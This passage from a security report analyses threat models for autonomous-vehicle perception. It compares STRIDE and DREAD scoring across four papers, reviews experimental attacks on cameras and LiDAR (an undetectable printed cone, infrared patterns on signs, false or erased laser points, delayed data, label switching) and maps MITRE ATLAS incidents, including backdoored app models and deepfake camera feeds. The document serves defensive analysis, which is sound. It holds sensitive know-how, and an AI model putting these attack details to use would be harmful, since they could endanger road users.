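| F4 to F6, between modules | Modules with excess permissions, faults in fusion | Inside one box | Not drawn | Conflicting sensors, altered obstacle data |
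| F7, commands | Out of scope | Attacks on brake and other control units | Replayed, random and blocked messages | Faked controller, flooded network, brake takeover |
| F8 and F9, training data | None | Cloud storage in general | None | Poisoned training data, in one line |
| F10 and F11, model file | Retrained model with a trigger | Malicious software update | Altered firmware | Malicious software update |
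| F12, event log | Disputed ownership of logs | Attacks on the monitoring module | Repudiation, but no log among the assets | Log drawn, no repudiation threat |

Forged satellite signals appear in all four models. False or blocked messages on the internal network appear in every model except Hoque and Hasan's, which deliberately excludes that network. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the teams drew on the same research and a threat may recur simply because it has a well-known demonstration. Three of the four papers cite a 2016 talk by Yan, Xu and Liu on attacking a car's sensors without physical contact, and Wong Paz and colleagues cite Hoque and Hasan.

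Some threats appear in only one model. Hoque and Hasan describe one in the Robot Operating System, a common framework for robot software in which modules publish messages that other modules subscribe to. A module with more permissions than it needs can publish messages it shouldn't. On the reference vehicle, a dashboard program with permission to publish objects could put a false car on F5. They also describe malicious software that infers where a car is going from how its driving software uses the processor's cache.

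Only Wong Paz and colleagues list voice-command exploits and fake update notices that trick the owner into installing malware. Only Yousseef and colleagues list draining the battery. Only Sheik and colleagues model attacks on roadside servers, including a rogue gateway that lets any device join the system.

Following a familiar threat through the vehicle can reveal unexpected effects. Hoque and Hasan trace forged satellite signals into the fusion software, where the signals can override noisy LiDAR data and make the car leave its lane. They note that a camera tracking the lane markings could detect this. Applied to the reference pipeline, the example shows that fusion can help an attacker as well as stop one, which a list of threats to F2 alone would miss. Hoque and Hasan also trace an emergency-brake attack from a false LiDAR object to the car's sudden stop, whereas most entries in the other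 models end at the component under attack.

### The same attack under different labels

Hoque and Hasan do not classify stickers on traffic signs under STRIDE. They reason that STRIDE assumes physically protected assets, so they list stickers as a separate physical attack, alongside smashing a sensor. They classify adversarial examples against the same kind of model as tampering. Their scheme therefore separates attacks that change data from attacks that change physical objects, although the detector makes the same mistake in both cases.

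Wong Paz and colleagues classify the altered sign as tampering and list it twice. "Tampering with the environment" includes printed images that mislead the sensors, and the recommended defence is to use several sensors. "Adversarial visual input" includes a stop sign that the detector misclassifies as a speed sign, and the recommended defence is to harden the perception model. They don't recommend signing the camera's images in either case, which the tampering label could suggest but which would be useless against an altered sign. The doubtful label didn't mislead them, probably because they had the attack itself in mind when they chose the defences.

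Other defences fit their threats less well. For an attack in which a smartphone makes the car detect objects that aren't there, the team recommends authenticating satellite signals. For an overloaded LiDAR, they suggest firewalls, which cannot block light. They label conflicting sensor readings as information disclosure, although no secret information is revealed, but they sensibly recommend comparing the sensors and giving each one a trust score. In these examples, the quality of the defence seems to depend more on how precisely the team described the attack than on which STRIDE category they gave it.

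Hoque and Hasan list the false car seen by a LiDAR under three categories. They classify the signals as spoofing, the points that deceive the model as tampering, and the sudden stop as denial of service. One published LiDAR experiment supports both the tampering and denial-of-service entries. All three descriptions are reasonable, but counting the entries would give three threats for what an engineer might consider one attack at three stages.

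Teams can easily miss a whole category of threats, such as repudiation. Wong Paz and colleagues drew a log of control commands but listed no repudiation threats among their 42. Microsoft's chart has an extra row for logs to prompt teams to consider repudiation. Hoque and Hasan considered an owner who claims after a crash that the log came from someone else's car, and a manufacturer that claims the log came from another maker's vehicle. Investigators would have to rule out both claims before relying on F12.

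### Scoring threats with DREAD

Three of the teams rank their threats with DREAD, a scoring scheme that often accompanies STRIDE. The analyst rates each threat on damage, reproducibility (how easily someone can repeat the attack), exploitability (how little skill or equipment it takes), affected users and discoverability (how easily someone can find the weakness). Sheik and colleagues, like Wong Paz and colleagues, take the average:

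Risk = (Damage + Reproducibility + Exploitability + Affected users + Discoverability) / 5

Sheik and colleagues rate each factor from 0 to 5 and call an average of 3.8 or more high risk. Yousseef and colleagues rate each factor from 1 to 3, add the ratings, and count a total of 12 to 15 as high. A score can therefore be interpreted only with its scale. Wong Paz and colleagues give forged satellite signals 3.8, which ties for the highest score in their list. Sheik and colleagues give them 3.6, which is medium risk on their scale.

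The factors fit vehicles badly because Sheik and colleagues' scale defines them in terms of websites. A 5 for exploitability means that an attacker needs only a web browser, and a 5 for discoverability means that the weakness is visible in something like the address bar. The appendix to *Securing Cloud-Assisted Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* gives attacks on the vehicle's camera a 5 on both factors, and their average of 4.8 is the highest of any vehicle component. The scale's wording can't justify that score, though cameras may be easy to attack.

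Damage has a similar gap, because its scale runs from nothing through compromised user data to complete destruction of the system or its data, with no level for injury to people. Wong Paz and colleagues give 34 of their 42 threats the top damage rating of 4, including a telemetry leak and a brake takeover, but rate a steering takeover at 3. Since damage hardly varies, the other four factors decide most of the ranking. A cloud data breach scores 3.8 overall and the brake takeover 3.4, an order few safety engineers would accept.

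Averaging also lets a low likelihood offset a severe outcome. Sheik and colleagues rate attacks on the electronic brake control module at 5 for damage and discoverability, 3 for affected users, and 1 for reproducibility and exploitability. The average of 3.0 is medium risk. If a newly published tool raised the two lowest ratings to 3, the average would rise to 3.8 and the threat would become high risk, although neither the car nor the potential harm had changed. Rating severity and feasibility separately, as the automotive standard ISO/SAE 21434 does, would have shown from the start that the attack was difficult but dangerous.

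The two entries for altered images show how unstable the ratings can be within one team.

| Entry in Wong Paz and colleagues | Damage | Reproducibility | Exploitability | Affected users | Discoverability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tampering with the environment | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2.8 |
| Adversarial visual input | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3.8 |

The first entry is somewhat broader because it also covers interference with radar-like signals, but that hardly explains why one is among the lower-scoring threats and the other shares first place. Their scores differ mostly in exploitability and affected users. Each of the first seven threats in the list scores 1 for affected users, while every threat from number 19 onwards scores 3 or 4. Perhaps different people rated different parts of the list, or the team changed its mind about whether "users" meant the people in one car or everyone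 who owns that model. Either reading is defensible for a road sign, which affects one car at a time but could deceive every car that passes.

The published models also contain errors. Three of the 42 printed scores don't match the average of their ratings. Two are off by 0.1. The third is for a buffer overflow in the modem, which could give an attacker control of the car's main outside connection. Its ratings average 3.2, but the printed score is 2.6. Correcting the score moves the threat from the bottom seven to the middle of the list. Sheik and colleagues write that they found no low-risk threats to vehicles among the real attacks, but their summary table counts three.

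The teams also disagree about whole kinds of attack. Yousseef and colleagues score physical damage to sensors or control units, as a denial of service, at the maximum of 15, and altered firmware in those units at no more than 9. Wong Paz and colleagues reverse that ranking, scoring the destruction of sensors at 2.8 and malicious code in a software update at 3.4. They explain that smashing a camera is easy but obvious, and that they expect it to be rare. This reasoning is sensible but could not directly affect the score, because DREAD has no factor for how likely an attacker is to want to carry out an attack or how quickly the owner would notice it.

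### How much weight the models can bear

The four models show that a small team can apply STRIDE to a self-driving car and produce a useful list of threats. An engineer who compared the reference pipeline with them would notice that it lacks a map, radio links and keyless entry. They would also have to consider the car's owner as an attacker, since Hoque and Hasan suggest that an owner might tamper with the sensors or the learned model to commit insurance fraud. Owners have unlimited time alone with the vehicle, so the boundary around its internal data flows looks much less secure.

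The models are poor evidence that STRIDE helps analysts find threats. Sheik and colleagues took attacks from an earlier survey and assigned STRIDE categories to them. Yousseef and colleagues tell the analyst to ask of a threat, "Does this attack involve spoofing?" Hoque and Hasan support most of their entries with a published attack. Used this way, STRIDE classifies threats the team already knows about. A search that starts from the parts of the diagram might reveal an unpublished attack, but none of the four papers describes such a search step by step.

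Sheik and colleagues come closest to an outside check by comparing threats from research with 63 real attacks from 2015 to 2022. Sensors are among the vehicle parts with the most high-risk threats in the research, but not in the real attacks. That could mean that researchers overrate sensor attacks, or that sensor attacks are rarely noticed and reported. The comparison also can't reveal a threat missing from both lists. The team warns that STRIDE and DREAD work poorly for multi-stage attacks, especially those using physical components, and for effects that arise between hardware and software. An attack in which a false car detection passes from the LiDAR through the tracker to the brakes involves both.

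A claim of completeness would require several analysts to model the same system separately and someone to compare their lists with known threats. None of these papers does this, and none reports which prompts its team considered and rejected. Hoque and Hasan say they left out the internal network, so a reader knows to look elsewhere for threats to F7. Wong Paz and colleagues don't explain why repudiation threats are missing from their list, so a reader can't tell whether the team dismissed them or never thought of them.

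## Experiments on sensors and perception models as a test of the catalogues

Threat models that start from published attacks can't show whether a catalogue is missing something. Experiments are a better test, because once researchers have made a detector fail, an analyst can check whether the catalogue has an entry for what they did. The six attacks chosen here reach the reference pipeline by different means: an object on the road, infrared light, false laser returns, missing laser returns, late data and unstable labels. Reported attack success rates are the share of frames or targets in which the attack caused the intended error.

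### Objects on the road

*A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Kim and colleagues, 2026) summarises a 2021 experiment in which Cao and colleagues 3D-printed a traffic cone shaped so that both the camera and the LiDAR missed it. The attacker knows the detection models in full but not the rest of the vehicle's software. The attacker can leave after putting the cone in the lane, so their distance from the car doesn't matter. Cao and colleagues counted collisions as success, and the vehicle hit the cone.

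Other changes to the scene cause the opposite error. Gupta and Passerone (2026), in *Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles*, describe posters that blend into the road surface and make camera-based detectors report objects that aren't there. They also describe a test in which researchers used a round mirror to reflect sunlight onto a 30 km/h sign, and the classifier read it as 80. The mirror costs very little, but the attack works only when the sun is in the right position.

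### Infrared light on a road sign

In *The Spectrum Strikes Back*, Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues (2026) mounted a rotating bar of infrared lights in front of a real stop sign and a German 30 km/h sign. The bar spins fast enough for a camera to record a solid pattern, which people can't see because the light is infrared. With the lights off, the sign stays readable through the spinning bar. An attacker can therefore switch the attack on for one chosen vehicle, which is impossible with a sticker.

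The team filmed each sign for 30 seconds from four distances and counted the frames that a classifier got wrong. The table gives the results for a display 30 cm across showing a full circle. ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt are widely used image classifiers that the team had trained on German traffic signs.

| Sign and classifier | 5 m | 10 m | 15 m | 20 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign, ResNet-50 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
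| Stop sign, ConvNeXt | 41% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 30 km/h sign, ResNet-50 | 3% | 77% | 100% | 56% |
| 30 km/h sign, ConvNeXt | 4% | 84% | 100% | 100% |

With the lights off, both classifiers read every frame correctly, so the bar itself did not cause the errors. The attack's success rates were low at 5 m, but a correct reading at that distance may come too late, because a car travelling at 50 km/h covers the stretch from 10 m to 5 m in less than 0.4 seconds. In night tests with car headlights, the success rate at 5 m against the speed limit sign rose to 100% for ResNet-50 and 88% for ConvNeXt.

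The attack works only if the camera lacks an infrared filter and its exposure lasts at least as long as one rotation of the bar, which rules out bright daylight. The attacker also has little control over the result. Both classifiers mostly classified the stop sign as "no vehicles", and it is hard to guess how a planner would respond to that label on an ordinary road. Kühr and colleagues did not test a whole vehicle.

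They call the attacker black-box because the method doesn't use the model's internal parameters. But to find the best position for the display, they ran the classifier on many simulated images. An attacker at the roadside would need a copy of the vehicle's model or a good substitute to do the same.

### False and missing LiDAR points

Mellon Zhang, Siddhant Panse and colleagues, in *A Large-Scale Evaluation Benchmark for Adversarial LiDAR Perception*, simulated two laser attacks on 195 recorded drives of about 20 seconds each from Waymo's public dataset. Their benchmark is called ATLAS but is unrelated to MITRE ATLAS, so "the LiDAR spoofing benchmark" is a less confusing name. The attacker stands near the road or moves alongside the vehicle, and knows the LiDAR's publicly documented scan pattern but nothing about the detector.

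To test injection, the team pasted the laser returns of a real car into scenes where there was no car, using between 100 and 1,000 points and usually placing the false car 15 to 20 m ahead. The attack succeeded if the detector drew a box that closely matched it. To test removal, the team deleted 90% to 100% of the points in a sector around a real car, using deletion rates from earlier hardware tests. This attack succeeded if the detector drew no matching box. Each attack lasted about 3.2 seconds, followed by an equally long pause.

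Injection succeeded in 7% to 54% of cases, depending on the detector and settings, and removal in 50% to 100%. The removal figures count only the frames in which the simulated laser fired. In the hardware tests, the laser sometimes failed to synchronise with the LiDAR, so removal would succeed less often over a whole attack.

The next table compares five of the nine detectors under the hardest injection setting for an object fixed in place on the road, and under removal across a 60-degree sector.

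| Detector | Frames it combines | False car accepted | Real car missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint | 1 | 32% | 77% |
| PHiM | 1 | 33% | 74% |
| LoGoNet, camera and LiDAR | 1 | 37% | 68% |
| MSF-8f | 8 | 54% | 54% |
| PTT | 32 | 50% | 50% |

Detectors that did better on ordinary data missed fewer real cars but accepted more false ones. One possible reason is that developers often enlarge their training data by copying cars from one scene into another, which closely resembles the injection attack. These detectors may learn to accept a pasted car as normal. The evidence is indirect because the team did not retrain the same detectors without the copied cars. If the explanation is right, a routine choice on F9 weakens the defence at F1 without any poisoning, and neither ATT&CK nor ATLAS would prompt an analyst to look for that.

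The detectors also gave many of the false cars high confidence scores. For most detectors and settings, at least a fifth of the false detections scored above 0.7. One repair considered for STRIDE, attaching a confidence value to each object on F4, would therefore let many of them through.

### Late data and lost tracks

An attacker can also cause trouble by delaying a correct result. Zhang and colleagues tested this on recorded drives with BEVFusion, a detector that combines camera and LiDAR data. They delayed the LiDAR data by one second but not the camera data. The detector then put some objects in the wrong place and missed others, including a vehicle 10 m ahead. This was a single illustrative case with an artificial delay, so there is no success rate or attacker's distance to report.

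Zhang and colleagues report that other researchers have caused delays of more than eight seconds in some tests. Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues describe SlowTrack, an attack that fills the camera's view with fake objects until detection and tracking fall behind. It caused crashes in 95% of attempts. They class its attacker as an insider who knows the model and changes its input directly. SlowTrack therefore enters at F3, from a computer inside the vehicle, and its crash rate is weak evidence of what someone at the roadside could do.

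The sixth attack targets the tracker. Zhang and colleagues changed a nearby car's label from "car" to "motorcycle" in recorded data. The tracker treated the motorcycle as a new object and, after half a second, discarded the car's track, including its movement history. The new track was too short for the prediction software to use, so the planner had no forecast for a vehicle that was detected in every frame.

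The team inserted the wrong labels by hand, so the test shows how a tracker handles unstable labels but not how easily an attacker could produce them. Earlier work had caused such errors with patches on real objects. Baidu Apollo and Autoware, two open-source driving systems, also use an object's type to match it from frame to frame, so the weakness probably affects more than one tracker.

### Coverage of the six attacks

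The marks in the following table are this report's own judgement. "Full" means that a catalogue's wording covers both what the attacker did and what went wrong, "partial" that it covers only one of these, and "no fit" that it covers neither. For ATLAS, two entries may be considered together.

| Attack | Nearest ATT&CK entry | Nearest ATLAS entries | Nearest STRIDE type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cone that both sensors miss | Partial. Manipulation of View (T0832) covers the planner's false picture but not the cone | Full. Physical Environment Access (AML.T0041) covers the cone, Evade AI Model (AML.T0015) the missed detection | No fit. Nobody altered data or posed as anyone else |
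| Infrared light on a sign | Partial. T0832, for the result only | Full. The same two entries | Full. Tampering with the light on F1 |
| False LiDAR points | Partial. T0832, for the result only | Partial. AML.T0041 covers the laser, but AML.T0015 doesn't cover an extra object | Full. Tampering with F1 |
| Missing LiDAR points | Partial. T0832, for the result only | Partial. AML.T0041 covers the laser, but the data no longer contain a car to identify | Full. Tampering with F1, or denial of service against part of it |
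| Late LiDAR data | Partial. T0832, for the result only, with Stuxnet's replay of old readings as a loose precedent | Partial. Denial of AI Service (AML.T0029) covers overloading a model but not sensors that are out of step | Full. Denial of service |
| Labels that make the tracker drop a car | Partial. T0832, for the result only | Partial. AML.T0015 covers the wrong label but not the lost track | Partial. Tampering with F1 covers a patch, but no type covers the lost track |

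Several marks are debatable. An analyst who thinks a person can tamper with the road itself would give the cone at least a partial fit under STRIDE. One who reads Evade AI Model broadly would raise both LiDAR attacks to a full fit.

ATT&CK has the same identifier in all six rows, so an analyst again has to record the cause separately.

STRIDE has the most full marks, mainly because its threat types are broad. "Tampering with F1" is a correct label for both infrared light on a sign and a laser that hides a car from the perception system, but an infrared filter on the camera stops only the first attack.

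ATLAS is the most informative of the three for the cone and the sign. Its weakness with LiDAR could matter in practice, because most analysts would file both injection and removal under Evade AI Model, although detectors rank almost in reverse order for the two attacks in the LiDAR spoofing benchmark. A team that tested only removal could choose PTT, which resisted that attack best, and record "Evade AI Model" as tested. But PTT accepted the false car in half of the injection cases, more often than most of the other detectors. The threat model should therefore list false detections and missed detections separately, even when they share an identifier.

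### Why an error may stop before the brakes

Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri (2025), in *Securing (vision-based) autonomous systems*, write that a weakness in perception "rarely remains isolated", because planning and control use perception's output with little human oversight. Zhang and colleagues argue nearly the opposite, that a successful attack on one component doesn't guarantee harm to the system.

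Both can be right about different things. An error on F4 reaches fusion and tracking because F4 feeds into them, but whether it changes the car's behaviour depends on what the later steps do with it.

Zhang and colleagues draw a graph for each attack. Each node is an attack, an error or a physical consequence, and has a few coarse properties, such as how precisely the attacker controls the error, how continuously it lasts and how close to the vehicle it appears. Each arrow has a condition that must hold for one node to lead to the next. For example, when an attack erases a car from LiDAR data and the detector misses it, the vehicle as a whole misses the car only if LiDAR dominates the sensor fusion. A collision follows only if the miss persists and the erased car is close.

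A success rate per frame can mislead about whether an attack hides an object continuously. Suppose a detector misses an object in 60% of frames, independently in each frame. The probability of missing it in five given consecutive frames is 0.6^5, or about 8%. In a two-second approach at ten frames a second, the probability of at least one run of five or more misses is about 48%, but the probability of missing the object in all twenty frames is only about 1 in 27,000. The tracker might lose the object briefly, but the detector would almost certainly detect it again.

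If the detector instead misses the object in every frame on 60% of approaches and in no frame on the others, the miss rate per frame is still 60%. But the probability of five misses in a row is 60% instead of 8%, and the probability of twenty in a row is also 60%.

Most real attacks fall between these extremes. A printed cone looks nearly the same from one frame to the next, so a detector should miss it in long runs. A laser that sometimes fails to synchronise would produce more scattered misses. In the infrared tests, ResNet-50 misread the speed limit sign in 56% of frames at 20 m. That percentage alone doesn't show whether the errors came in runs, which would be much harder for a tracker to correct. Researchers could report the longest run of errors with almost no extra work.

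As a rule of thumb, Zhang and colleagues rate an attack's continuity as medium at best if it works in fewer than 90% of frames. A tracker can raise that rating to high, because it fills gaps in a false object's path just as it corrects scattered missed detections of a real one. They note that sustaining a prediction error over six frames is much harder than causing one in a single frame.

Detectors that combine several frames have a similar effect. In the LiDAR spoofing benchmark, a four-frame detector missed the target in about 47% of cases after one attacked frame, and in about 90% once all four frames were affected. When the laser stopped, the miss rate fell to about 15% with the next clean frame, although the other three frames were still corrupted. The detector gives most weight to the newest frame, so it recovers quickly, but a single bad frame can also cause many misses.

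Ordinary software choices can also stop an attack. In one experiment that Zhang and colleagues review, objects placed around a parked car made the prediction software expect the car to pull out, so the self-driving vehicle braked hard. Apollo doesn't predict the movement of stationary objects, so the same attack would fail at that step. Apollo also uses its learned predictor only when another vehicle is close and the road has no clear lane markings. Nobody designed these rules as security measures, and a software update could remove them without anyone noticing the lost protection.

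An attack's success also depends on the vehicle's physical characteristics. According to Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues, Wang and colleagues found that existing attacks that hide objects from a detector had failed to affect the whole vehicle, largely because their designers had ignored how cars brake and steer and where the cameras sit. Wang and colleagues then built these factors into a new attack and raised the success rate by about 70%. Early failures of this kind may therefore show only that the attackers hadn't yet accounted for these factors.

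The taxonomy separates two ways an attack can turn a wrong output into a failure. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses an error that should lead to a particular outcome, such as reversing the predicted steering angle so that the car leaves its lane, while in an untargeted attack the attacker causes any error and observes the result. Targeted attacks are more effective but require more knowledge of the system. The infrared attack on signs is closer to an untargeted attack, which is one reason to be cautious about predicting a crash from its success rates.

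### What fusion stops, and what gets past it

Sensor fusion, which combines data from several sensors, can help a vehicle withstand an attack on one of them. If a laser erases a car from the LiDAR data, the camera may still detect it. Zhang and colleagues found that researchers had tested only 4 of 59 attacks on object detection or localization against a system that combines sensors. It is unknown whether the other 55 would achieve their published success rates against such a system.

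Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues seem to contradict this, since the attacks in their taxonomy divide fairly evenly between vehicles that combine different sensors and vehicles that don't. The difference probably arises because they included only experiments that ran a whole driving system, and such systems often have sensor fusion built in. They conclude that fusion remains vulnerable, but add that almost every attack on it needed full knowledge of the model. This requirement is an obstacle for a roadside attacker, unless the model leaks or a substitute behaves in much the same way.

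The attacks that survive sensor fusion do so in different ways. The printed cone defeats both sensors at once. The frustum attack, which Gupta and Passerone describe, changes only the LiDAR data but keeps the false points consistent with the camera image, so a check for agreement between the sensors does not detect it. Its designers tested it on five models with three kinds of camera-LiDAR fusion. Forged satellite signals can push a car off the road if the attacker waits for moments when the fusion software gives them more weight than the other sensors. The delay attack uses genuine data from both sensors but misaligns it in time.

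In the LiDAR spoofing benchmark, LoGoNet, which combines camera and LiDAR data, missed the car in 68% to 100% of removal cases, even though the attack left the camera images unchanged. This may be because both kinds of data feed a single learned model that relies on LiDAR to locate objects. A separate camera detector whose output counted independently might have done better. LoGoNet is only one model, but its results are enough to show that listing "uses sensor fusion" in a threat model does not establish that a second sensor can correct the first.

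The reference pipeline hides part of this problem because F1 combines light, laser returns and radar echoes in a single flow. An analyst who works through F1 once is not prompted to ask which sensor still works during an attack, or what would happen if two failed together. Drawing one flow per sensor would add a few prompts and make both questions obvious.

### Threats that nobody has properly studied

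Zhang and colleagues used the graphs to find twelve paths that are possible in principle but absent from the literature. They include the label-switching and delay attacks. Several others combine known methods, such as attacking both the camera and LiDAR, or both the satellite receiver and the inertial sensor. One would place false objects beside the road to exploit a planner that is too cautious. Another would use a sequence of different attacks to keep a vehicle stuck at a junction.

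The team tested three of the twelve. In the third, they shifted the car's estimate of its own position by less than a metre. All the other vehicles then appeared to have moved, and the software predicted that one of them would accelerate towards the car. The detector and the tracker had both worked correctly. An attacker might produce such a shift with forged satellite signals on F2.

Jamshidiyan Tehrani and colleagues looked for gaps by classifying published attacks. They searched for papers published between January 2017 and January 2024, found 9,748, and kept 21 that described attacks on a learned model and reported how the whole vehicle responded. They sorted these under 12 top-level categories, including the attacker's knowledge, the attacked object, the model's error and the vehicle's failure. Eighteen of the papers concern cars, three concern drones, and none covers ships, lorries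 or spacecraft. One describes an attack on prediction and planning, and none describes an attack on a learned model for localization or control.

The claim about localization doesn't mean that localization is safe. Zhang and colleagues list several attacks on it, including one in which a single roadside torch corrupts the map a vehicle builds as it drives. The taxonomy's selection rules exclude these attacks, for example because the target isn't a learned model, nobody reported the vehicle's behaviour, or the paper appeared too late. Before planning research around an "unstudied" threat, a team should check how the survey chose its papers.

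The taxonomy's 21 papers also can't be used to estimate how often a wrong model output leads to a crash, because its editors excluded papers that reported a wrong output without any effect on the vehicle. They note a lack of research on why some attacks don't spread from the model to the vehicle.

The ATLAS maintainers could reasonably accept the label-switching attack as "feasible" once someone has carried it out with a real patch. An analyst using STRIDE can identify an attack before anyone has carried it out, but may still overlook an attack that needs two data flows if they examine each flow separately.

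### How far the results carry over to real vehicles

Most of the evidence comes from simulators and recorded data. Simulation is cheap, harms nobody and lets researchers repeat a crash many times, but it also gives the attacker unusual freedom to alter the scene. In recorded data, the vehicle can't respond to an attack. When the LiDAR spoofing benchmark inserts a false car, the recorded vehicle drives on as before, whereas a real one might slow down and record the next frame from a different place. The benchmark's designers say their rankings still need confirming with real laser equipment.

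The experiments also account poorly for vehicle speed. Kühr and colleagues filmed a real sign with a real camera, but from fixed distances, so their tests don't include motion blur or the changing viewing angle from an approaching car. A laser is also harder to aim at a moving sensor than at a parked one.

The driving software in the 21 papers is often old. Apollo and the driving agents that come with the CARLA simulator appear repeatedly because researchers can download and change them. Commercial systems may have better detectors or additional checks that nobody outside the company knows about, but they may also have weaknesses that open-source systems lack. Some of the papers used real Tesla cars, but none is more recent than January 2024, and the cars' software has probably changed many times since.

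The evidence for Zhang and colleagues' graphs is also limited. Two experts drew each graph separately and then settled their differences. Fifteen researchers later reviewed graphs of papers they had written or knew well. At least 90% rated the graphs correct or largely correct on each of six points, but only 53% approved of how the graphs represent uncertainty. The reviewers were well placed to spot a misreading of a paper, but they could not tell whether an attack that worked in that paper would also work on an untested car.

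## What recorded incidents show

Researchers have made detectors fail in many ways, but their experiments can't show whether anyone outside research tries the same thing. MITRE's July 2026 ATLAS file contains 68 case studies of attacks on AI systems. MITRE labels 18 as incidents and 50 as exercises, in which researchers or red teams played the attacker. None of the 68 involves a car, drone or industrial robot.

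### Cameras and faces in ATLAS

In two of the exercises, the attackers used Physical Environment Access, the ATLAS technique for changing what a sensor records. MITRE's red team used a printed pattern to make a commercial face identification service return a wrong identity that the team had chosen. Unlike a person at the roadside, the team had a valid account, so it could query the service beforehand to learn which people it recognised.

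The other exercise resembles the yellow-mark backdoor. Microsoft researchers found 54 Android apps, including some that recognised banknotes or checked faces, whose models they could alter so that a visual trigger in front of the phone's camera would override the normal output. The researchers changed finished models instead of poisoning training data, and did not get the altered apps onto anyone's phone. On the reference vehicle, an attacker would first have to get the altered model past the signature check on F10.

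Going by their descriptions, only one of the other 66 case studies arguably involves an altered physical scene. In that case, a man filed at least 180 false unemployment claims in California between October 2020 and December 2021 and received at least $3.4 million. He obtained forged driving licences that combined stolen identities with photos of himself in wigs, then wore the same wig in the selfie that the verification company ID.me asked for. The face comparison was correct, because the selfie and the licence showed the same man, but the check on the licence failed to detect the forgery.

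MITRE records this fraud, in which a man wore a wig, under Evade AI Model and not under Physical Environment Access. If MITRE added the second label, this case alone would qualify Physical Environment Access for the grade "realized" instead of "demonstrated".

In two other case studies, the attack replaces the camera's output and leaves the scene unchanged. In Shanghai, two people bought face photos on an online black market, turned them into videos with blinking eyes, and fed these to the tax office's face recognition service through modified phones. They collected $77 million with fake invoices. The second case is ProKYC, a tool sold to criminals that replaces the live camera feed with a deepfake video when someone opens a financial account. MITRE describes how a buyer could use the tool, so the case is good evidence that the tool is sold but weaker evidence of any particular theft.

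On the reference vehicle, both attacks would enter at F3. The attackers could carry them out because they owned the phones. Unlike a stranger, a car's owner controls its computer, which is another reason to include the owner among the possible attackers.

A fourth incident, which may be the most informative, involved a commercial system for detecting phishing pages that used image classifiers to recognise copied brand logos. Norton's researchers found from the system's logs that some criminals had blurred, cropped or restyled the logos. These simple changes defeated the classifier that compared logos, but independent checks elsewhere in the system still flagged the pages. The criminals did not need the optimisation methods that most research papers study. The result is only weak support for sensor fusion, because a vehicle has less time for such checks and its sensors may share a weakness.

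### Incidents elsewhere in the pipeline

The incident evidence is stronger for the slower loop, in which recordings become training data for a new model. The table maps seven incidents to the reference pipeline by analogy, because none involved a vehicle.

| Incident | What the attacker did | Nearest place | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|---|
| California benefit fraud, 2020–2021 | Wore the same wig in a forged licence photo and a selfie | F1 | ID.me |
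| Shanghai tax fraud, from 2018 | Replaced a phone camera's feed with a generated face | F3 | Ant Group's security team |
| ProKYC, 2024 | Sold a tool that replaces the camera feed | F3 | Cato Networks' researchers |
| Ransomware variants, 2020 | Uploaded altered samples to a shared malware collection | F8 | McAfee's researchers |
| PyTorch package, December 2022 | Published malware under the name of a genuine software component | Training service | PyTorch |
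| Exposed Ray clusters, from 2023 | Took over computers that run AI workloads | Training service | Oligo's researchers |
| Malicious models, 2025 | Hid malware in model files on a public site | Training service | ReversingLabs |

The ransomware case is the most relevant to F8. Someone submitted many mutated copies of one ransomware program to VirusTotal, a site where security companies share suspicious files. Most of the copies wouldn't run, yet several companies' systems began to classify them as that ransomware. The victims' own tools supplied the wrong labels, so the attacker didn't have to break into any system. A maker that labels its images automatically could produce false labels for doctored signs in a similar way.

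In a March 2025 exercise, researchers at the security company Skyld extracted models from the Google Photos app, including some that the app stored in encrypted form. They captured the encrypted models after the app had decrypted them for use. Encrypting the model file on F10, a common defence, would therefore stop an eavesdropper on the update from reading the model, but it might not stop an owner who can inspect the vehicle's computer while the detector runs.

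MITRE also uses the label "incident" for cases that were not successful attacks, so counting all 18 incidents as successful attacks would overstate how many succeeded. In one, a researcher discovered that Clearview AI, a face recognition company, had misconfigured its code repository. MITRE writes that future versions of the company's software could have been compromised, but does not report that anyone compromised them. In another, malicious code in an Amazon programming tool failed to run because of a syntax error.

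### A survey from 2022

Surveys of real attacks soon go out of date because the sources keep growing. In *Threat Assessment in Machine Learning based Systems*, Tidjon and Khomh (2022) collected 89 attack scenarios. About two-thirds came from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI systems, and the rest from ATLAS and the research literature. They broke the scenarios down into tactics and techniques, which they related to model types and stages of the model lifecycle. They also examined 854 software repositories for known weaknesses.

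Attackers most often targeted the data collection, training, testing and use stages. Convolutional neural networks, a design long used for recognising images, were among the most targeted models. These networks also have other uses, so the finding is not necessarily evidence about cameras. One ATLAS exercise from that period fooled a convolutional network that inspected internet domain names.

Tidjon and Khomh's "real-world" scenarios include exercises. They took 15 scenarios from ATLAS, the same number that MITRE's *October 2021* (2021) gives for that month's release. If these are the same 15, MITRE now labels 11 of them exercises. The AI Incident Database also covers accidents, so the count of attacks depends on how the researchers separated attacks from ordinary failures.

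They also used the database and the literature to find techniques that ATLAS lacked, and proposed additions. That was a useful test of a catalogue with about 30 techniques, but it provides little evidence about the July 2026 file, which has 101. The number of case studies rose from 15 to 68 over the same period. Of the 68, 35 are newer than the September 2025 release, and nearly all of those 35 concern language models, AI agents or the supply of models and software. The two exceptions that involve a camera are ProKYC and a similar exercise with deepfake video.

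The repository results may be less dated. OpenCV, a widely used image-processing library, was among the repositories with the most prominent vulnerabilities. The most common weaknesses across all repositories were denial of service and buffer overflows, in which a program writes past the memory set aside for its data. A doctored recording uploaded on F8 might exploit such a flaw when the training service opens it, so tampering with a recording could give an attacker control of a server. This route is not available on F1, because an attacker cannot send a malformed file through a camera lens.

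### Interference with satellite positioning

Interference in daily use is much better documented for F2 than for F1. Aircraft and ship crews have reported jammed or forged positioning signals for years, particularly near war zones.

These attacks do not require a learned component. A satellite receiver calculates its position geometrically from the timing of radio signals, and it accepts a well-made forgery because civilian signals have traditionally carried no proof of who sent them. The interference therefore shows that people deceive sensors outside the laboratory, but not that they deceive perception models. The lack of a learned component also explains why ATLAS has no case study of the interference.

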